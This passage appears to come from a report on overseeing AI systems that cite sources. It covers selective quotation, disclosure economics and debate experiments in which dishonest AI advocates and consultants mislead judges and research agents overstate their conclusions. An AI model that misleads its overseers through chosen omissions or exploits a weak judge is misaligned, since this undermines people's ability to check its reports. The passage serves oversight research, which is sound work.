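The simplest remedy is to show the reader the sentences before and after each quotation. Once software has located the passage, it can add these without input from the system that chose the quotation. In the table of six examples, one extra sentence on each side would expose the cut qualifier, the pronoun, the rejected view and the subgroup result. *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026), a study of misleading news previews, similarly found that effective correction often depends on restoring omitted context rather than on extensive rewriting.

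It is hard to know in advance how much text to show around a quotation. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) argues that missing context matters only if adding it would change the verdict, and gives an example where the problem became apparent only after someone had checked the claim. A fixed window of a few sentences is therefore a guess. A wider window catches more of the relevant context, but if each of ten quotations comes with a full page, the overseer must again read a long document.

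A window also gives little protection against a system that searches for passages whose surrounding text doesn't show that the quotation is misleading. In the trial report, the sentence right before the subgroup result exposes the problem, but the discussion section of a longer paper might mention the same result amid a page of speculation about younger patients. No window, however wide, can reveal a newer edition of a guideline or the other 19 trials in a review.

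### Requiring the strongest contrary passage

An overseer can also ask for the passage that counts most against the claim. For the trial report, this would be "The drug did not reduce relapse overall." This works however far apart the two passages are, so it suits long documents where a window fails. It can also work for superseded advice if the search covers newer documents.

Selection can also make a true claim look false. If each of 200 passages has a 1% chance of seeming to contradict the claim, at least one will do so 87% of the time. A contrary passage is therefore weak evidence on its own. The overseer has to compare it with the supporting passage and decide which is more specific, more recent or closer to the question. If the source is a review with 19 negative trials and one positive trial, quoting one passage for each side can make the evidence look evenly balanced.

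A system arguing for a claim can also present a weak objection as the strongest one, and an overseer who has not read the source cannot tell. The obvious solution is to have a different system search for the strongest objection, but that system needs to look beyond the evidence the first one gathered. The method in *Integrating Causal Reasoning into Automated Fact-Checking* (2025), for instance, flags possible cherry-picking when two pieces of evidence for a claim are inconsistent, so it would miss a conflicting passage that the first system left out.

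Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) built a search of this kind in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*. For each main conclusion in an AI-written research report, one model searches all the cited documents for supporting passages, and another searches them for passages that limit or contradict the conclusion. A judge model then rates from 1 to 5 how far the conclusion overstates the combined evidence. A rating of 3 or more counts as a material overstatement.

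Across seven systems and four sets of questions, the share of materially overstated conclusions ranged from 23% for GPT-5.6 Luna on one set to 93% for Gemini Deep Research on another. The systems wrote these conclusions in their own words rather than quoting. The judge may have been too strict, since a human annotator agreed only 62% of the time when it rated a conclusion 3 or higher.

One likely cause is that the systems had not read most of their sources. Luna opened 19% of the pages it cited and Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2%. For the rest, they relied on search results. A system that has seen only a snippet cannot report a qualification further down the page. The researchers therefore gave the two models the full documents, instructions to match each conclusion to the strength of its evidence, or both.

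| What the model received | GPT-5.6 Luna: overstated conclusions | Claude Sonnet 5: overstated conclusions |
|---|---|---|
| Web search only | 29% | 61% |
| Web search and instructions | 26% | 44% |
| Full documents | 23% | 51% |
| Full documents and instructions | 12% | 25% |

Passages from the two searches also helped models correct their reports. When Singha Roy and colleagues gave each model the extracted passages and asked it to revise its report, scores on an expert-written marking scheme rose by 4.4 points for Luna and 12.0 for Sonnet 5. Giving the models the full documents instead raised the scores by 4.1 and 9.7 points and required five to ten times as much text.

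### Sampling the source at random

Random sampling shows the overseer passages that the system did not choose. After the system states its claim, software draws these passages from the source and displays them alongside the system's quotation.

If the software draws 20 of the 200 passages in the earlier example, the chance that two or more seem supportive is 93% if the claim is true and under 2% if it is false. Seeing two or more therefore favours truth by about 55 to 1, far more than the advocate's single quotation does, and the overseer reads only a tenth of the source. Sampling is the best remedy for an unrepresentative choice of quotation, because it shows what the source is like as a whole.

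Sampling is a poor way to find one decisive sentence. If a 200-sentence paper states only once that the drug did not reduce relapse overall, a random sample of 20 sentences has a 10% chance of including it. Most sentences in a paper are also irrelevant to any particular claim. The overseer could sample only from relevant passages, but then someone other than the system under oversight should decide which passages are relevant.

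### Scoring coverage

An overseer can measure omission directly by calculating coverage, the share of the relevant facts that an answer presents. This requires a list of those facts. Santillana (2026), in *Precision Is Not Faithfulness*, used Formula 1 racing, where software can derive such a list from timing data. For a question about a driver's tyre strategy, the list contains the number of pit stops, the laps on which they occurred, the tyre changes and the finishing position.

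Six models explained decisions from a sample of 207 cases in English, Spanish and Portuguese. Santillana measured precision (the share of an answer's claims that the data supported) and coverage, and combined them into an *F*1 score. These are the results for Portuguese:

| Model | Precision | Coverage | *F*1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.815 | 0.844 | 0.829 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.886 | 0.511 | 0.648 |
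| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.855 | 0.495 | 0.627 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.850 | 0.493 | 0.624 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.855 | 0.483 | 0.617 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.887 | 0.462 | 0.608 |

Grok ranks first and Claude last on precision alone, but they swap places when coverage is also counted. Claude's lead is then large, but the other five models are within 0.04 of one another, so Grok's last place means little. In English, Grok had the highest combined score of the six, although a content filter had removed about a third of its cases. The rankings by precision and by *F*1 differed in all three languages. Santillana found a similar but milder effect with weather forecasts, which contain fewer facts to omit.

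Prompting models to include every fact the data supported did not reliably improve coverage. Average coverage across five models fell from 0.60 to 0.47, and only two improved. Grok's coverage dropped from 0.84 to 0.27. Measurement problems may have contributed to such a large drop, since Santillana also reports that failed calls to the scoring model could count as zero and had once reversed a ranking.

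Most documents do not come with a complete list of relevant facts. A model can write one, as in *DECOR*, but it may miss the same facts as the system it is checking. The facts also need weights. If the two sentences of the trial report count equally, quoting either one alone gives 50% coverage. But a doctor deciding whether to prescribe the drug generally needs the first far more than the second. With weights of 3 and 1, the first sentence alone would score 75% and the second 25%.

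When an answer consists entirely of exact quotations, its precision, in the sense of agreement with the source, is always 1. Its *F*1 score therefore depends only on coverage, and a system can get a perfect score by quoting the whole document. A length limit prevents this, but the system must again choose which passages to quote. Even within the limit, it can place the decisive sentence in the middle of forty others, where a hurried reader may well miss it.

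## What can be inferred from evidence chosen by an interested party

An overseer may see only the passages that a system with a stake in the answer has chosen to quote. Economists have studied this problem since about 1980, usually with a salesman in place of the AI system and a buyer in place of the overseer. They found that a sceptical buyer can sometimes learn everything from a salesman who can hide facts but cannot invent them. The conditions for this are strict, and checking quotations with a string match meets only some of them.

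### Claims that nobody can check

Economists call a message "cheap talk" if it costs nothing to send and the receiver cannot verify it. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much such a message can convey when the two sides want somewhat different things. Their sender knows a number that the receiver does not. In equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its own strategy, the sender reports only which of several ranges the number falls in. (Kono and Kandori (2021), in their *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, corrected the proof but confirmed the result.)

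Suppose a patient's ideal dose is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 mg. The doctor wants to give the ideal dose. An adviser knows the ideal dose but wants the doctor to give 10 mg more. If the doctor believed exact figures, the adviser would add 10 mg to each one. But the adviser can credibly say "below 30" or "above 30". The doctor then gives the middle of the range, either 15 mg or 65 mg. When the ideal dose is exactly 30 mg, the adviser wants 40 mg, which is equally far from both. The adviser prefers 15 mg when the ideal dose is below 30 mg and 65 mg when it is above, and so has no reason to lie.

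The closer the two sides' interests are, the more the receiver can learn. If the adviser in this example wanted an extra 25 mg or more, the doctor would learn nothing.

A system assigned to argue for one answer shares even fewer interests with its overseer, because it gains when the overseer accepts that answer, whether or not the document supports it. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2026), in *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs*, note that cheap talk cannot influence a rational receiver when the sender always wants to push the receiver's belief in the same direction. An unsupported statement that the drug works would therefore be worthless as evidence. A verified quotation can still be evidence, because the system cannot forge a passage, although it can withhold one.

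### How silence can reveal the truth

Suppose a trial report gives the number of relapses a drug prevented per 100 patients, and this number is equally likely to be 30, 10 or 0. The system has read the report and gains more when the overseer's estimate is higher. It can quote the number or stay silent.

| What the overseer takes silence to mean | Estimate after silence | Figures that the system gains by quoting |
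|---|---|---|
| 30, 10 or 0 | 13.3 | 30 |
| 10 or 0 | 5 | 30 and 10 |
| 0 | 0 | 30 and 10 |

If the overseer infers nothing from silence, its estimate stays at 13.3, the average of 0, 10 and 30, and the system quotes the figure only if it is 30. The overseer can work this out, so it takes silence to mean the figure is 0 or 10 and lowers its estimate to 5. A system with a figure of 10 then does better by quoting it. Only a figure of 0 remains unquoted, so the overseer can infer it from silence.

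This argument is known as unravelling. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, extends it to statements that are true but vague. If a seller says a box contains at least six apples, buyers should conclude that it contains exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven" and charged more. Buyers assume the worst the statement allows, so the seller might as well give the exact number.

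*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) gives a short proof that an overseer who reasons correctly can infer the true figure from evidence chosen by a system that benefits from a higher estimate. Let *v* be the true figure and *m* the overseer's estimate after hearing from the system. The system can always quote *v*, so it never chooses a message that leaves *m* below *v*. An overseer who reasons correctly is right on average, so *m* and *v* have the same average. Since *m* is never below *v*, the two must be equal every time.

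Milgrom also describes an equilibrium in which the buyer ignores every report, so the salesman says nothing useful. He dismisses it as unreasonable because a buyer who received a precise and relevant report would have reason to use it.

### The assumptions

Unravelling requires all of the following:

- The system cannot forge evidence, and the overseer can check it at no cost.
- The overseer knows that the system has the evidence.
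- The system can show all of it, and the overseer can understand it.
- The overseer knows which answer the system favours and treats silence as bad news.

A string match detects forged quotations, but the overseer cannot use it to check whether the system has withheld anything. Milgrom, by contrast, assumes that the buyer can verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know".

A system could also quote the decisive sentence of a technical paper to an overseer who cannot understand it. Grossman gives the similar example of a doctor who wants to explain a contribution to the study of ulcers to a patient, who might first need four years of medical training.

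### When the overseer does not know what evidence exists

Silence is harder to interpret if the system may have had nothing to quote. Kartik and colleagues use a model of this kind, which goes back to the economist Ronald Dye's work in 1985. Let *p* be the probability that the system has the evidence and *π* the overseer's estimate before hearing anything. Let *h* be the probability that a system with evidence hides it, and *μ* the average value of the hidden evidence. After silence, the overseer's estimate should be

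[(1 − *p*)*π* + *phμ*] / (1 − *p* + *ph*).

In the trial example, suppose that the report may not state the figure at all and that the overseer cannot tell.

| Chance that the report states the figure | Figures that the system quotes | Estimate after silence |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 30 and 10 | 0 |
| 90% | 30 and 10 | 3.3 |
| 60% | 30 and 10 | 8.9 |
| 40% | 30 only | 10.8 |
| 10% | 30 only | 12.8 |

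At 40%, a system that finds a figure of 10 does better by not reporting it, because the overseer will then estimate 10.8. The overseer reasons correctly but cannot tell whether the system found no figure or withheld a low one.

An overseer can learn from a missing quotation by asking for passages that almost certainly exist. Trial reports normally state their main result, so a system's failure to quote it should count heavily against the drug. It is much harder to draw a conclusion when a system quotes no warning about older patients, because many reports contain none.

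### When the system can show only a few passages

Unravelling also fails if there is too much evidence to show. Milgrom considers a buyer who can take in only *k* of the salesman's *N* observations. In one equilibrium, the salesman reports the *k* most favourable, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one reported.

Suppose a review covers ten trials, each of which independently found a drop in relapse between 0 and 20 percentage points, with every value equally likely. The system may quote two results and chooses 18 and 15. An overseer who takes these as typical will estimate an average drop of 16.5 points. A sceptical overseer assumes the other eight results lie between 0 and 15, with an average of 7.5, and estimates (18 + 15 + 8 × 7.5) / 10 = 9.3 points.

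This correction removes the bias but does not recover the hidden results. Like the earlier calculation for an advocate searching 200 passages, it also depends on knowing how many results there are. With four trials instead of ten, the same two quotations would imply an average of 12. Software can count the sentences in a document, but someone has to decide how many of them are relevant. Milgrom suggests treating *N* as unknown to the buyer but does not pursue the idea.

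### Adding an opponent

A second system that gains from the opposite answer can make up for some of what the overseer doesn't know. If one system quotes the trial report's result for patients under 40, its opponent can quote the report's statement that the drug did not reduce relapse overall. The overseer then sees both quotations without having to know that the second passage existed or suspect that the first system left something out.

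Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, find that competition can reduce or even eliminate the receiver's need for background knowledge and strategic sophistication if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. In other settings, the receiver needs both competition and scepticism. As Gentzkow and Kamenica summarise the condition, all the information is revealed if, whatever the truth is, some party wants the receiver to know it.

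If two systems both gain when the overseer approves a risky action, neither has a reason to quote a warning against it. Even a system with an opposing incentive has to find the contrary passage and recognise its importance. The overseer cannot take this for granted if both systems are copies of a model that tends to miss such passages.

Adding an opposed party can leave the receiver worse off if disclosure is penalised, according to Kartik and colleagues. Suppose a system loses points for each quotation it gives an overseer. It then withholds some evidence that is only slightly better for it than what the overseer infers from its silence, because quoting would gain it less than the penalty. If the system has an opponent, it also expects the opponent's evidence to move the overseer's estimate closer to the truth, which here favours the system. Silence therefore hurts it less, so it quotes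 less than it would alone. In some cases the overseer loses more information this way than the opponent adds.

A penalty for concealment makes each party disclose more when the other does. Kartik and colleagues give the example of Honda, which US regulators fined $70 million in 2015 for failing to report hundreds of death and injury claims. If neither side faces any cost, the opponent does not change what the system discloses.

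This is a reason for an overseer to make quotations easy to supply and to penalise a system when someone later finds a relevant passage that it left out. The model does not fit debate exactly, because its parties hold separate pieces of evidence, while two debaters usually read the same document.

### Deciding what to check

An overseer can run a string match on every quotation but may have time to read the surrounding pages for only one or two. In *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2004) study a listener with a similar limit. The speaker makes a claim about two facts, and the listener can check only one.

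In their example, a worker has had two jobs, and an employer wants to hire the worker only if both went well. Every applicant says that they did, and the employer has time to interview only one previous boss. Each possible response is wrong for someone:

| Response to "both jobs went well" | Applicant who gets the wrong decision |
|---|---|
| Reject without checking | One who did well in both jobs |
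| Ask the first boss | One who did well only in the first job |
| Ask the second boss | One who did well only in the second job |

Whatever rule the employer adopts, the error probabilities for these three applicants add up to at least 1. Choosing at random only changes how the errors are divided among them. Glazer and Rubinstein call this lower bound the L-principle and use it to find the rule with the fewest errors.

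The best rule depends on the claim. Suppose each applicant has had two jobs, each scored from 0 to 1 with all values equally likely, and the employer wants applicants whose scores add up to at least 1. If the employer always checks the first job and hires anyone who scored at least 1/2 on it, a quarter of the decisions will be wrong. Checking one of the two claimed scores at random would also be wrong a quarter of the time. If applicants choose which job is checked and the employer hires those who scored at least 2/3 on it, only a sixth of the decisions will be wrong, and no rule has a lower error rate. The threshold is higher because applicants will choose their better job.

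For some claims about how the two facts relate, random checks work better. Suppose a lawyer claims that two witnesses contradict each other, and the judge can investigate only one of them. Each testimony has ten possible versions, and all 100 combinations are equally likely. The judge can ask the lawyer to state both testimonies, investigate one at random and accept the claim if it matches what the lawyer said. This gives an average of 5 errors across the 100 combinations, while any rule without randomness gives at least 9. But if the lawyer claims that the two testimonies agree, the judge can do no better than always reject the claim, even with random checks.

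With two facts, the best rule is wrong at most a third of the time. For quotations, these results suggest that an overseer should let the system choose its best passage when one strong passage would largely establish the claim, but should hold that passage to a higher standard than a random one. If the claim is that two passages conflict, the system should first commit to what each means in context, and the overseer should then pick one at random to read closely.

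### Proving presence and proving absence

A single quotation can prove that a document contains a passage, but it cannot prove that the document contains nothing to the contrary. Let *c*(*q*) be 1 if passage *q* contradicts the system's claim and 0 if it does not. The two statements are

∃*q*: *c*(*q*) = 1 (some passage contradicts the claim)

∀*q*: *c*(*q*) = 0 (no passage contradicts the claim).

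One passage is enough to prove that a contradiction exists. To prove that none exists, the system would have to go through every passage, but an opponent who can read the whole document needs only one counterexample to refute that claim.

Computer scientists make a similar distinction between the classes P and NP. P contains yes/no questions that a fast program can answer without help. NP contains those for which a "yes" has a short proof that a fast program can check, even if the proof is hard to find. A quotation corresponds to that proof. The comparison is loose, because software can quickly list every passage in a document, and the slow part for an overseer is judging what each one means.

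*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) uses these classes to explain why an opponent might help a limited judge. Let *H* be the judge's decision on a question *Q* after seeing statements *x*, *y* and so on.

| Procedure | Condition for a "yes" | Class of questions |
|---|---|---|
| The judge decides alone | *H*(*Q*) = 1 | P |
| One system supplies evidence | Some *x* makes *H*(*Q*, *x*) = 1 | NP |
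| An opponent replies once | Some *x* makes *H*(*Q*, *x*, *y*) = 1 for every reply *y* | Σ₂P |
| The systems alternate for many turns | The system arguing for "yes" can win whatever its opponent does | PSPACE |

PSPACE contains every question that a program can answer with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. The judge still does little work, because the debate follows only one line of argument. If both systems play as well as possible, the outcome of that line reflects every argument they could have made.

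Irving and colleagues illustrate this with prime numbers. Suppose a system states how many primes are below about a million and how many of them are in the lower half. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must also be wrong. The opponent points to that half, the system splits its count again, and after 20 rounds they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to add the counts and check whether that number is prime.

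A claim about how often a 10,000-word document mentions liver damage can be split in the same way, and 14 halvings would narrow the dispute to a single word. A claim that the document favours the drug on balance is much harder to split, because no single sentence settles it. Irving and colleagues recognise that arguments built from many pieces of weak evidence are a problem. They propose that debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater has overstated their confidence in it.

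The theory shows what optimal play could achieve, not what actual models and people will do. It relies on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues regard as an empirical question. They also require that when debaters reveal part of a source too large for the judge to read, that part not be a lie. Two systems cannot usefully debate the result of a coin toss if the judge never sees the coin. In debates about documents, a verified quotation can meet this requirement.

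### Showing a judge part of an image

Irving and colleagues tested the idea with MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. Two agents saw the whole image, and each committed to a digit, one correct and the other wrong. They took turns revealing pixels to a judge, a small neural network that saw nothing else. The agents couldn't lie about a pixel but could choose which ones to reveal.

The judge, trained on random pixels, identified 48.2% of the digits from four random pixels and 59.4% from six. When the agents chose the pixels, the honest agent won 85.2% of the debates with four pixels and 88.9% with six. Those rates fell to 59.7% and 74.4% when the dishonest agent did not have to name its digit in advance.

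The agents could reveal only pixels that contained part of the digit. The dishonest agent found it particularly easy to pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues suggest that the honest agent could have refuted an 8 if the rules had let it reveal a blank spot where an 8 would have a line. Like a set of quotations, the revealed pixels could not show that something was missing.

This experiment compared debate only with random selection, so it did not show whether debate was better than a single advocate. An August 2026 experiment made that comparison. It divided each image into 36 cells and revealed four of them. The six sets of images were digits, items of clothing and colour photographs, each in an ordinary version and one processed to remove simple clues.

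A single advocate said what the image showed and chose all four cells to support its answer. In debate, an opponent chose two of the four. The main measure was how often the advocate, or the first debater, answered correctly. Each gave whatever answer it expected to score best with the judge, with no built-in preference for the truth.

The judge identified 99.2% of ordinary digits when it saw the four most helpful cells, but 60.6% when it saw four random ones. The question was whether an agent trying to win would choose cells that informed the judge.

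The experimenters first used a fixed judge trained on random cells. They varied how hard the agents optimised their choices, from picking cells at random to picking the best available. When the agents picked at random, the advocate gave the answer that the judge favoured on average across all possible selections. This average is a type of ensemble because it combines many separate judgements.

As the single advocate selected harder, its accuracy fell by 3.1 to 22.8 percentage points across the six sets, because it found unusual combinations of cells that fooled the judge. Debate's accuracy stayed roughly flat, and at full strength it was 4.8 to 22.9 points higher than the single advocate's. But debate's best results were less than one point above the ensemble's on four sets and at most 2.9 points above on the other two. The opponent mostly prevented the advocate from exploiting the judge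 and added little information.

The experimenters then trained judges on the cells the agents actually chose, so the judges could learn to account for selection. These judges could also see the advocate's answer.

| Procedure | Correct answers: ordinary digits | Correct answers: processed clothing images |
|---|---|---|
| Single advocate | 94.4% | 75.5% |
| Debate, two cells at a time | 93.4–94.1% | 75.4–76.2% |
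| Debate, one cell at a time | 88.3–88.9% | 65.5–67.5% |

The ranges cover three scoring rules. Debate no longer had a meaningful advantage. It did clearly worse when the agents alternated one cell at a time, and the experimenters could not explain why. The trained judges mostly accepted the advocate's answer but penalised lies they could detect, which was enough to keep the advocate fairly honest.

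Judges who could not see the advocate's answer did better when they knew who had revealed each cell. On ordinary digits, under one scoring rule, this information raised their accuracy in two-turn debates from 87.0% to 92.3%. It made little difference when the judges could see the answer.

### From images to documents

The 2026 experiment supports the view that genuine fragments can mislead a judge who treats them as a random sample, and that a judge who has learned how the other side selects them can correct for much of the problem. An overseer reading quotations should therefore know who chose them, how many passages were available and what the chooser stood to gain.

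Debate and the ensemble probably scored closely because the task used images. Four random cells often contain enough of a digit to identify it, so averaging over random selections works well. Four random sentences from a long report will usually be irrelevant to the question. Debate could have a larger advantage over random selection on such reports, because the agents would look for relevant passages.

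The image agents also had no way to explain their evidence. A debater working with text can point out that "it" refers to a different drug or that a later sentence withdraws a claim. Such explanations could help a judge who has the right passages but cannot see how they fit together. When the experimenters let agents attach a one-bit symbol to each cell, accuracy hardly changed, but one bit carries much less information than a sentence.

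Finally, the trained judges had many images with known answers. An overseer who needs help with unread documents usually has few such examples, and people cannot practise on tens of thousands of cases whenever a new model comes out. Human overseers may therefore be closer to the fixed judge, which a single advocate could fool, though having an opponent helped to protect it.

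## Experiments in which debaters quote to a judge who cannot read the source

The agents in the image experiments did not argue in words, but since 2022 researchers have run similar experiments with text, usually a short story. People or models who have read the story argue for different answers to a question about it and support them with quotations. If quotations give a weaker overseer useful evidence, judges who rely on them should choose the right answer more often.

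### The hidden-passage design

Most of these experiments use QuALITY, a multiple-choice reading test on long texts, many of them science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words. The test's creators gave some people 45 seconds to search a story for each answer and let others take as long as they wanted. Experimenters usually pick questions that most of the hurried readers got wrong and the unhurried readers got right. They also cut the four possible answers to two, the correct one and a wrong one that readers found tempting. Because the stories are fiction, general knowledge is of little use to a judge who has not read them.

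Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, ran their debates as follows.

1. Two copies of a model receive the whole story. Each argues for a different answer and places any quotations between special tags.
2. A program searches the story for each tagged quotation. It labels the quotation "verified" if it finds the words and "unverified" if it does not.
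3. The debaters read each other's arguments and write new ones, for three rounds in all.
4. The judge reads the question, the two answers and the transcript, and chooses an answer. The judge has instructions to trust only verified quotations.

If a debater quoted the story without the tags, the program did not check or label the quote. In consultancy, the model defended the wrong answer half the time and answered the judge's questions between rounds.

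The program ignored both capital letters and punctuation, so a "verified" label did not quite guarantee an exact quotation.

### The first experiments with excerpts

Judges in the earliest QuALITY debates could see the story, but only briefly. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) gave 194 online workers 90 seconds with the text to answer each question. Professional writers had prepared a short argument for each answer and chosen one to three excerpts to support it. Workers saw the story alone, the story with the excerpts, or the story with the excerpts and arguments.

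The table shows accuracy on about half the questions, those with a wrong answer that had tempted both hurried and unhurried readers.

| What workers saw | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Story | 68.0% |
| Story and excerpts | 73.3% |
| Story, excerpts and arguments | 71.7% |

The excerpts helped, but the arguments added nothing. In a survey afterwards, 21 of 91 workers said they had ignored the arguments, some after finding them too misleading.

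Part of the benefit probably came from faster searching. Clicking on an excerpt took the worker to that place in the story, and the median time per question fell from 69 seconds to 54. Workers could also read the sentences around an excerpt, which a judge in a hidden-passage debate cannot do.

When workers could see the arguments, the share who chose an answer also rose by 4.2 percentage points with each extra excerpt supporting it. This may be because there was more to quote for better-supported answers, but an overseer should still be wary of a system that tries to win by quoting more.

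*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up by the same group, tested whether replies would make the arguments more useful. Writers answered each argument with a counter-argument that had its own excerpts. The team picked sixteen judges for their accuracy in a pilot and gave them up to five minutes with the story for each judgement. The judges chose correctly 74.8% of the time with the excerpts alone and 72.2% when they also had the arguments and counter-arguments, a difference that was not statistically significant.

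The judges could consult the story in both main experiments. The results therefore do not show what happens when it is hidden, but they suggest that the excerpts contained most of the useful information.

### Human debaters and a hidden story

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) hid the entire story from the judge. Their 19 participants, most of them from New York University's debate team, took turns as debaters, consultants and judges. A debater could write 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotation. A consultant had twice as much space, so the judge received the same amount of text either way.

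Software highlighted exact quotations in yellow. It also listed them beside the transcript in the order they appear in the story, so a debater could not easily mislead the judge about which event came first.

After each round, the judge gave a probability for each answer and decided whether to continue. The judge's final score was

*S* = log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*,

where *p* is the probability that the judge gave to the correct answer and *t* is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who stopped at once with 50% on each answer would score −1. One who gave the correct answer 80% after continuing twice would score −0.42. Judges therefore had a reason to report their real confidence and to stop when another round was unlikely to tell them much.

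Judges chose correctly in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. Consultants quoted an average of 402 new characters per round, compared with 362 for the two debaters together. By the end, judges had seen 5.8% of the story in a consultancy and 3.5% in a debate. They did better in debates despite seeing less of the story, probably because they could give some weight to a claim that the opponent had failed to refute.

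Debate's advantage depends on how often the consultant argues for the wrong answer. Dishonest consultants deceived judges 40% of the time. Overall accuracy was 74%, so judges must have been right about 88% of the time when the consultant was honest. At those rates, consultancy would match debate's 84% if the consultant argued for the wrong answer one time in seven, and would beat it if the consultant did so less often. This estimate is rough because judges who knew that a consultant was usually honest would probably question that consultant less.

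When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, debate's advantage over consultancy disappeared. Judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. GPT-4 quoted less than half as much new material as the human experts, and 35% of what it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3% for people. It was also bad at defending wrong answers. When it was a consultant, judges were right 87% of the time if it defended a wrong answer and 74% if it defended the correct one. Current models are much more persuasive, so this result is weak evidence about them.

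### Training the debaters

Ansh Radhakrishnan, a researcher at Anthropic, reported more encouraging results with models in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*. Each debater, a version of Claude 2, wrote one statement without seeing its opponent's. A program labelled each quotation as verified or unverified, and even a harmless copying error made a quotation unverified.

Radhakrishnan trained the debater with reinforcement learning. Each side's reward was the judge model's logit for that side's answer minus its logit for the other answer. The judge learned at the same time from questions with known answers. Over 50 training steps, its accuracy on new questions rose from 73.1% to 77.7%.

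A blind judge, which saw only the question and the two answers, scored about 67% whether or not it was trained. Many of these questions were therefore easy to guess, and reading the debaters' statements raised accuracy by 6 to 11 percentage points. The debaters could quote as much as they liked, but the amount they quoted stayed roughly constant during training.

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) helps separate the effect of hearing both sides from the effect of having them respond to each other. In "double consultancy", the judge reads a case for each answer, but neither consultant responds to the other.

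| Procedure | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|
| One consultant | 73.5% | 56.7% |
| Double consultancy | 82.2% | 62.0% |
| Debate | 82.5% | 65.7% |

Hearing from both sides accounts for nearly all of debate's advantage over a single consultant on the easier questions, and more than half of it on the harder ones. This suggests that an overseer may gain more from getting quotations from a second system with the opposite goal than from a long exchange between the two systems.

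### Debate between stronger models

Khan and colleagues used GPT-4-Turbo for both sides. The model wrote 16 drafts of each argument, and a second copy that had not seen the story picked the most persuasive one. A full transcript was limited to 900 words. In the main test, 21 people made 953 judgements of debates and consultancies on 47 questions. GPT-4-Turbo also served as a judge, without access to the story.

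| What the judge received | Human judges | Model judge |
|---|---|---|
| Question and answers only | 60% | 48% |
| Consultancy | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |

With the whole story in its input, the model judge answered 92.5% of the questions correctly. Khan and colleagues measure how much of the difference a procedure makes up:

gap recovered = (accuracy with the procedure − unaided accuracy) / (accuracy with the story − unaided accuracy).

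For the model judge, debate recovered about 60% of the gap and consultancy about 13%. Human judges did better with both methods. With debate, they came close to the 89% that people had scored on hard QuALITY questions while able to read the text, although that figure probably underestimates how well readers could do on the questions chosen here.

Human judges were no more accurate when they could comment and ask questions after each round than when they only read a finished debate, even though commenting let them steer the debaters towards whatever they were unsure about.

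Judges were more accurate when they were more confident. Discarding verdicts with a confidence below 75% left 65% of the questions and raised accuracy to 94%. Combining the verdicts of up to six judges, with more weight for the confident ones, raised it to between 95% and 98%. An overseer could therefore accept confident verdicts and send the rest to someone who will read the source.

The team also tested what happens when the advocates become more persuasive, since training a model to win over a judge would have that effect. They rated 20 versions of four models on the Elo scale, which chess players use. If two debaters have ratings *E*₁ and *E*₂, the first should win with probability

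1 / (1 + 10^((*E*₂ − *E*₁)/400)),

so a debater with a 100-point lead should win 64% of the time. Model judges became more accurate as the debaters' ratings rose, because the stronger debaters gained more when they argued for the correct answer. More persuasive consultants had the opposite effect. They improved most at defending wrong answers, and the judge had nobody to point out what they had left out.

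### Quotations without arguments

Khan and colleagues also tested quotations and arguments separately. The debaters could only quote the story in one version, only argue in another, and do both in the third. GPT-4-Turbo again played every role, and the team ran the comparison for both debate and consultancy.

The judge did worst with arguments alone and best with quotations alone. Without quotations, an advocate for the wrong answer can invent a plot that supports it, and the judge cannot tell. With quotations alone, the advocate has to find real sentences that seem to support the wrong answer, which is usually harder than finding support for the right one. When the advocate can also argue, it can explain away sentences that count against its answer.

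In one story from Parrish and colleagues' second study, an alien ship has captured some people, and its machine tells them that its masters "will be displeased" if they arrive damaged. The question is what the ship cares about most. The writer defending the correct answer quoted this line to show that the ship wanted to deliver its passengers unharmed. The writer defending the wrong answer quoted the same line and argued that bounty hunters typically want their captives unharmed, though the story never mentions bounty hunters. A string match would verify both quotations but would not catch the false idea, which appears only in the second writer's argument.

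*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) argues that one side's framing in a debate can steer how the judge interprets the evidence, even when both sides are limited to true statements and the verdict is correct.

This is the most direct evidence that quotations are a more reliable signal than arguments, but it comes from a single model judge. Michael and colleagues warn that the stories are in the public domain and have probably appeared in models' training data. GPT-4-Turbo scored only 48% when it saw just the questions and answers, so it was not recalling the correct answers from those alone. A few exact sentences might still have helped it remember the rest of a story, which would give quotations an advantage they would not have with a private document.

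The evidence from people is less direct. In a pilot for their second study, Parrish and colleagues had some judges answer from the excerpts alone before seeing the story, but they used the pilot to select judges and set time limits. In both of their studies, people did slightly better with excerpts alone than with arguments added. Thirteen of the 16 human judges who answered a survey for Khan and colleagues said they relied mostly on the quotations. The 2024 team kept the arguments in its main debates because they seemed more natural for human readers.

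### Why judges chose the wrong answer

Michael et al. and Khan et al. both read the transcripts in which human judges had chosen wrongly. The table shows how often each problem contributed to these errors. One error could have several causes.

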